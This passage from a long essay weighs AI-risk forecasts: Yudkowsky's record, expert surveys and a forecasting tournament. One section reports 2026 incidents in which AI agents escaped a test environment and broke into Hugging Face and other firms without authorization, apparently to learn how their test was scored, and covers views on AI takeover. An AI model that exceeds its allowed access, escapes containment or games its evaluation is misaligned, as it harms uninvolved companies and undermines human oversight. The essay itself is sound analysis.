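Garfinkel later published a list of his mistakes. He wrote that he had not given enough support for his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he found his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier, formed the impression that some overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the cases that came to mind first. A commenter pointed out that both of the clear failures came from the same early stage. Garfinkel still believed that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

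### Forecasts that can be scored

Judging Yudkowsky's record fairly would require predictions that weren't chosen because they were wrong, but he has made few that can be scored. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" because he fears that a stated number would be worse than his intuition. That may be true for him, but a forecaster who won't name dates can't build a record that outsiders can check.

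In late 2021 Yudkowsky made an exception. He and Christiano were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in less predictable jumps. Each estimated the probability that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent and Christiano about 8 percent. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

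Both men had thought this unlikely, so neither can claim to have foreseen it. But Yudkowsky had considered it twice as likely:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally on AI progress should therefore favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after an AI reached gold. If none had, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and Christiano would have gained only slightly.

As the calculation shows, a theory earns credit by predicting what happened better than its rivals did. If Christiano had also said 16 percent, the medals would have given us no reason to trust one of them over the other. Forecasters also have to state their probabilities before the result, because a theory that is revised after each result will always fit. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo said that his own more gradual picture fitted the success of recent AI better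 than Yudkowsky's did. He admitted that this "loses points for being post-hoc", since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

One success at odds of 2 to 1 is also little evidence, about as much as one hint in the earlier information cascade example. And it concerns how fast AI learns mathematics, which bears only indirectly on whether AI will kill anyone.

Members of the community often cite COVID-19 as a second success. In February 2020, people on LessWrong were discussing how to prepare for a pandemic while many Western officials still described the risk to the public as low. One of the best-known warnings, by the writer Jacob Falkovich, appeared on February 27. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency four weeks earlier, and American share prices had already fallen about 12 percent from their peak. Falkovich gave his warning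 before most governments and many newspapers did, but after infectious disease specialists and many investors had recognized the danger.

Some members wrote about the virus earlier than that, and they deserve more credit. Measuring how much would require counting the members who said nothing or expected the virus to fade, as well as any earlier outbreaks that the community wrongly feared. Without that count, the episode is modest evidence that members will act on an alarming trend before it is respectable to do so. It is weaker evidence about their judgement of AI, because people can learn from the many epidemics that came before.

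### What the agent incidents of 2026 test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company. An investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then reported that its own agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta reported that its agents had broken into one. The Nation describes further cases that outside researchers uncovered. Nobody had authorized the agents to break into any of these systems.

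Many people who already feared AI saw the incidents as confirmation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report, said the Hugging Face case felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that future agents would hide their actions better, so there might never be such a clear warning again. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

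A few months before the incidents, Marcus had quoted a very different verdict in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. It came from another writer, Casey Mock, who said that the forecasts of the "doomer community" had been "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock was thinking largely of politics. In his view, the forecasters had assumed that everyone would respond sensibly to careful arguments, and had not considered what the American government might do once they had convinced it that AI was the hinge of history. Marcus added that by exaggerating how soon general AI would come, the forecasters had given AI companies free publicity and helped them grow. He feared that people would ignore the warning when general AI really did arrive.

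Mock's criticism of their politics may be fair, but "nearly without exception" describes a whole record, and the passage Marcus quotes contains no count. Marcus's own evidence is more specific, though some of it is now out of date. He reprinted a list of language models' faults that he wrote in the summer of 2025, when he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where they truly acted without human intervention. A year later, hundreds of agents did so against a real company. But his forecast was that it "beggars belief" to expect every fault on the list to be solved within two or three years, and that period has not ended. He also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, so he disagrees with the people he criticizes more about timing than about whether to prepare.

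The incidents fit the old idea of instrumental convergence quite well, since the agents broke into real systems in pursuit of an ordinary goal. METR judged that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. But the incidents don't match another of the old warnings, the basement scenario of 2008, in which the first sign of trouble would have been a machine that nobody could stop. The 2026 agents showed no superhuman intelligence, according to The Nation, and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. A run of limited failures that people can study is closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected.

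Hanania (2026) gives a more optimistic reading in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* He argues that most of the alarming AI incidents happened in tests with safeguards switched off. He compares this to engineers removing a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, crashing it, and concluding from the damaged dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He also observes that cars, railways and aircraft all killed people soon after their invention, so early accidents are normal for an important technology.

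The crash-test comparison is useful because behaviour in a test without safeguards is a poor guide to how often a finished product will misbehave. But a crash test damages only the dummy and the car, whereas these agents harmed companies that had no part in the test. The barrier meant to contain the agents was also a safeguard, and it failed. Hanania's point about early accidents is stronger, because people made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes. That method works as long as each accident leaves someone able to study it, and he and Cotra disagree about whether AI accidents would.

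Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing instead. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls it "doom trolling" when companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous. A marketing motive could explain why executives talk about extinction before selling shares. It explains the incidents less well, because outside investigators brought many of them to light, as The Nation notes.

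An invented example shows how much the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before they happened, someone estimated the chance of incidents like these by 2026 under three views. She gave them 60 percent on the alarmed view, that AI will eventually escape human control; 40 percent on the view that AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary accidents; and 5 percent on the view that language models can't do anything complicated by themselves.

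| View | Probability before | Chance of the incidents | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will escape control | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Ordinary technology, ordinary accidents | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Models can't act by themselves | 30% | 5% | 4% |

The incidents raise the probability of both the alarmed view and its main rival a lot, at the expense of the view that the models were not capable enough to cause trouble. But the likelihood ratio between the alarmed view and its main rival is only 1.5, so an alarmed forecaster who treats the incidents as proof has compared her theory only with the weakest alternative.

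Later evidence could better show which of the two remaining views is right. If Hanania is right, serious incidents should become rarer as companies restore safeguards and learn from their mistakes. If Cotra is right, they should continue as agents become more capable, but some will be harder to detect. A fall in reported incidents would therefore fit either view, unless independent investigators could look for the ones that companies had missed.

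## What do AI researchers believe about the danger?

Yudkowsky and his critics are a few people, and an outsider may care more about what the thousands of researchers who build and study AI systems think. Since 2016, several groups have asked these researchers how dangerous they believe AI is.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group with roots in the early AI-risk community, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group's page on the third survey, says that almost all of that survey's questions matched those in the first two.

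*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the first round, reports that 352 of 1,634 researchers replied, or 21 percent. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent, as it was in 2022 and 2023.

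The 2022 round had about 700 participants. For the next round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues, about one in seven of those invited. Some were asked more directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares, who later adapted the question for their Harvard audience.

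AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10 percent response rate. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was now 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

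A small change in researchers' answers could have doubled the median in fourteen months, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of them say 10 percent or more, the median can stay at 5, and a few more such answers will move it to 10. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure of 51 percent is at the top of that range, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

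Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive changed much more. The table shows the year by which researchers' combined forecasts gave it a 50% chance of arriving.

| Survey | Researchers | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Opinion hardly changed for the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper on a separate survey from late 2019, found that newly contacted researchers had views similar to those of the 2016 respondents. A small group who answered both times moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, which could have been chance. The forecast date then came about 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers expected to wait 45 years in 2016, but only 18 by 2024. That is within the range of 16 to 25 years that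 Armstrong and Sotala found common among earlier forecasters, though these respondents reached it by shortening a much longer estimate.

### How the question shapes the answer

Researchers gave a very different date when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2024 round, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. Portfolio says the survey team could not fully explain the gap. The gap is a good reason not to quote 2042 on its own.

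Answers about extinction were steadier. AI Impacts replied to critics in its *FAQ* that it had asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023, with medians of 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the other. One version covered only the next 100 years and another had no time limit, yet both had a median of 5 percent. Researchers may think nearly all the danger will come in the next century, or they may be using 5 percent to mean "unlikely but not absurd", whatever the period.

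All four versions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023. He argued that these questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part after reading them.

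The figure is much lower when the question is open-ended. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, and the share was similar in universities and industry. A larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human goals. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers were far more interested in who uses today's systems and what harm might follow than in existential risk.

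The two results are compatible because the open question measures what researchers think about most, while the direct one measures how likely they consider a particular outcome once they think about it. A researcher may not mention a risk unprompted and still give a sensible estimate of it when asked. Even in the AI Impacts survey, extinction was not the leading concern. Eighty-three percent of the 2024 respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

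### The nine in ten who did not reply

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not answer, and those worried about the risk may have been more likely to reply. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, a survey result of 40 percent, for example, would mean that only about 20 percent of the profession were concerned, which he considered a significant revision.

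His example follows a simple formula. If *s* is the share of respondents who are worried, and worried people are *r* times as likely to reply as others, then:

share of everyone invited = *s* / [*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)]

For the 2024 result, *s* is 0.51. If *r* is 3, the true share is 0.51 / (0.51 + 3 × 0.49), or about 26 percent. For the true share to be 5 percent, *r* would have to be about 20. Since only a tenth of those invited replied, that would mean practically every worried researcher answered the email. Non-response could therefore easily halve the headline figure, but it is very unlikely to bring it as low as 5 percent.

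The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled from. Some of the most prominent recent warnings came from those companies, but nobody has surveyed a random sample of their staff to find out whether they are more worried than other researchers.

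A survey's results can depend heavily on who takes part. Even before the talk, the Harvard audience's median answer was roughly ten times that of the AI researchers who had answered nearly the same question in 2023. Kestin and Soares thought self-selection probably explained part of the difference, along with changes to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

Polling language models can't make up for the researchers who don't respond to surveys. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. He cautioned that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Treating the models' answers as further evidence could therefore mean counting the same researchers twice.

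### A median can hide two camps

The median prediction in the 2023 survey was 5 percent. The mean was more than three times as high, so a minority must have given much higher numbers than everyone else. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, mistakenly called 5 percent the "mean prediction."

Suppose that 51 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 1 percent and the other 49 put it at 40 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is about 20 percent, although nobody's estimate is close to 20. If two researchers switch from 1 percent to 40 percent, the median rises to 40 percent and the mean only to about 21 percent. An outsider couldn't tell from either average that the profession had split into two groups.

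The real answers are more spread out than that, but Field's survey found two camps, and most of his respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. If AI Impacts' respondents are similar, many of them estimated the chance of extinction without knowing one of the main arguments for expecting it. Their median would then be weak evidence about whether that argument is sound, though it would still be useful as the impression of people who know the technology well.

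Unfamiliarity can't explain all the doubt. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the predictions of doom can't be tested. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, questions the claim that an AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus. He says that assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Nate Soares of MIRI suggests that a self-improving AI could create its own organisms in an automated laboratory. Most machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of whether Soares or Xing is right, so a poll of them can't settle the question.

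### What counts as a catastrophe

Part of the disagreement is about what "doom" means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Two expert panels from 2025 and 2026 show how much the definition matters.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the threshold as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population, or about 830 million people. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

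Researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revise their ratings. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts put the chance of such harm by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risk categories.

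| Survey | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI kills at least 10% of the world's population | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP | Same | By 2050 | 2% |
| MIT | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% in 18 of 24 categories |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |

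LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 830 times as high as MIT's, and an event can meet MIT's definition without killing anyone. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. The MIT categories also include environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, which could easily reach that cost without putting humanity in danger of extinction. Both panels could be right. If the chance of an MIT-scale catastrophe by 2030 were 10 percent, and 3 percent of those catastrophes killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of the larger disaster would be 0.3 percent.

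The MIT result is also hard to reduce to one number. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. If all 18 came from the same event, it would be 10 percent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the MIT study, defines the experts on its panel as people with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Some of them nominated colleagues, and others put themselves forward through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. People who work on AI's harms know more about them than most programmers do, but they are also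 self-selected.

The LEAP and AI Impacts results are harder to reconcile by comparing definitions. Extinction would meet LEAP's threshold, so its experts can't consistently put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 5 percent. But the AI Impacts question has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment, which could happen without AI killing a tenth of humanity. These differences may explain some of the gap between 5 and 10 percent, and some may come from having asked different people.

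### Support for slowing down

A researcher can believe AI is dangerous without wanting to slow its development. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 29 percent preferred the current pace, and 34 percent preferred a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 percent. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey of researchers, in which four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent favoured pushing ahead.

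In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey was conducted online between October 1 and 9. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow down, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. More than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher.

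This majority is not directly comparable with the 34 percent of 2024, because the questions and the respondents differed. Cybernews accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including preprints, while AI Impacts required publication in one of six leading venues. With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half despite the 55 percent result. An online sample that isn't random could be further off. Opinion may still have shifted, since in the meantime hundreds of AI agents had broken into a company, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

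Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent of respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, while 9.7 percent expected an extremely negative one. The most common choice for the greatest danger of the next ten years was malicious use by people, at 37.9 percent. Someone can expect AI to benefit humanity, worry most about misuse, and still want companies to slow down.

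### What signatures can show

Open letters, which attach famous names to a claim, get more attention than surveys. In 2023 many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

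*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, went further. More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* described the letter more strongly, as urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown. A signatory could support creating a way to slow development without wanting a slowdown yet.

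Neither document measures how common the worry is, because nobody knows how many people read it and decided not to sign. The July letter's 1,100 signatures would be 11 percent of the people who saw it if 10,000 had, but only about 2 percent if 50,000 had. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared for their jobs or never opened the email. The 2023 statement didn't give a probability either, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 90 percent could both sign it.

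A thousand signatures can come from a tiny minority of a large profession. For example, more than 1,000 people with scientific credentials have signed a statement expressing doubt about Darwinian evolution. The National Center for Science Education responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve could sign, and it got more than 1,400 signatures.

Interviews with company insiders have the same weakness. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of those companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade itself calls the sample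 unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members were overrepresented.

Signatures and bylines show who is willing to be publicly associated with an idea. When I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, most AI researchers did not take up the idea. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discussed the possibility, and its authors included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It would be hard to dismiss that group as ignorant about AI, although a group of eminent scientists can still be wrong.

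### Is the concern still niche?

AI researchers' views depend on the concern. About half of those who answered a survey in 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparable. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, the true figure would still be about a quarter. RAI UK's own survey found few people raising the subject, but RAI UK concluded that the language of existential risk had moved beyond a niche and become a more mainstream way to think about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 1,277 American adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad.

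The belief that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe is no longer niche. Even in 2016 it was more common among researchers than many critics assumed, since the median survey respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance. Sceptics who discounted the worry because they thought experts ignored it should no longer discount it for that reason. They needn't treat the experts' numbers as measurements of the risk, though, because the numbers are guesses about something that has never happened.

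Yudkowsky's view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is far from the typical researcher's. Three quarters of the 2024 respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 25 percent. Far fewer researchers believe the danger is the most important problem in the world than believe it is real, judging by the 3 percent of researchers who named it as their main concern.

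## Why do skilled forecasters and specialists disagree, and who has been more accurate?

AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but few have a measured record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters are generalists who do have such a record. They did unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified them, helped run a contest in 2022 in which both groups answered the same questions about human survival. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

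### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

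Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, moved into mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The institute could not judge in 2022 whether forecasts about 2100 were right, so it instead offered bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded other people and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

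The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. The specialists in the last two rows are those who worked on AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
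| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. Even so, both groups named AI as a priority when the institute asked where the world should put extra resources.

Some of the gap came from disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance that AI would be able to cheaply replace human labour by 2070. When the institute told them to assume that roughly this kind of AI would exist by then, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction, to at least 1.5 percent. That is half the specialists' figure, so a superforecaster who came to expect AI much sooner would, by her own estimates, have to move much closer to their view.

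### Four months of argument

Almost none of the participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing elusive clues about the distant future. They thought it would be less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when they couldn't be embarrassed by the outcome.

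In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will stay manageable for some years and then suddenly become dangerous, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to give low estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They may have predicted well because their own views were typical of the group. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, and in a group where most members put the risk low, this assumption is most accurate for those who also put it low. The result is therefore not clear evidence of better judgement,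 though a sceptic might take it that way.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain their higher estimates for nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

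The specialists did better than the superforecasters on four questions about AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last column divides the specialists' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
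|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters much slower. All four results came out as they did because language models improved faster than most people expected. If we count them as one surprise, the ratio is roughly 2.5 to 1 in favour of the specialists as judges of AI progress. That is a real advantage, but one good guess could produce it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be right only if the results were independent.

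Climate specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than outsiders did. That expectation made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate, so the AI results alone don't prove that specialists understood their subject better.

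Individually, neither skilled forecasters nor specialists beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

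### Later misses on AI

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd has an interest in this conclusion because he argued publicly in early 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. As an important exception, he notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

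Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little for the case in front of them, much as Kahneman advised. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Scott Alexander wondered in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, whether AI might be an exception, where it works better to reason from a big idea, such as that larger models will keep getting better. Some experts he consulted saw no special problem. They thought the many misses between 2022 and 2026 amounted to one large miss, and that even good forecasters can be expected to make a few of those.

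We should expect superforecasters to underestimate the pace of AI progress again if their method fails on AI, but not if they were unlucky once. The tournament's next batch of answers, due in 2030, will help distinguish between these explanations. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent, so a yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

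### From test scores to extinction

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. It ranked participants by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the rankings with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the rest, which weakens two popular arguments. Sceptics argue that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent deserves more trust than the specialists' 3 percent because superforecasters are better forecasters, but they were not better on these questions. People alarmed about AI argue that the specialists' estimate deserves more trust because the specialists saw AI progress coming.

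It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that forecasting skill and good judgement about extinction are unrelated. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen and bioweapons as well as AI, and a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which hides real relationships. Suppose that true skill has a correlation of 0.4 with the estimates of risk, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The correlation that a researcher would expect to see is then:

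0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2

With a hundred participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the researcher would miss it roughly half the time. A moderate correlation in either direction could easily have gone undetected in the tournament.

There is also little reason to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to very long-range ones. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But when the tournament began, the year 2100 was about 95 times as far away as that 300-day range. Tetlock himself doubted that forecasts many years ahead would be useful, and the tournament was partly meant to test this.

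A missed forecast is relevant to a risk if people said in advance how the two are connected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists after 2030, but the researchers found that models had already done so.

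The experts therefore had reason, based on their answers, to raise their estimates, but not to 1.5 percent, because the test measured only one of the abilities they had assumed. They also thought that safeguards on the models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Participants in the 2022 tournament had dozens of questions to answer, so they might have failed to agree about AI because they lacked time. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the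 median worried specialist spent 31.

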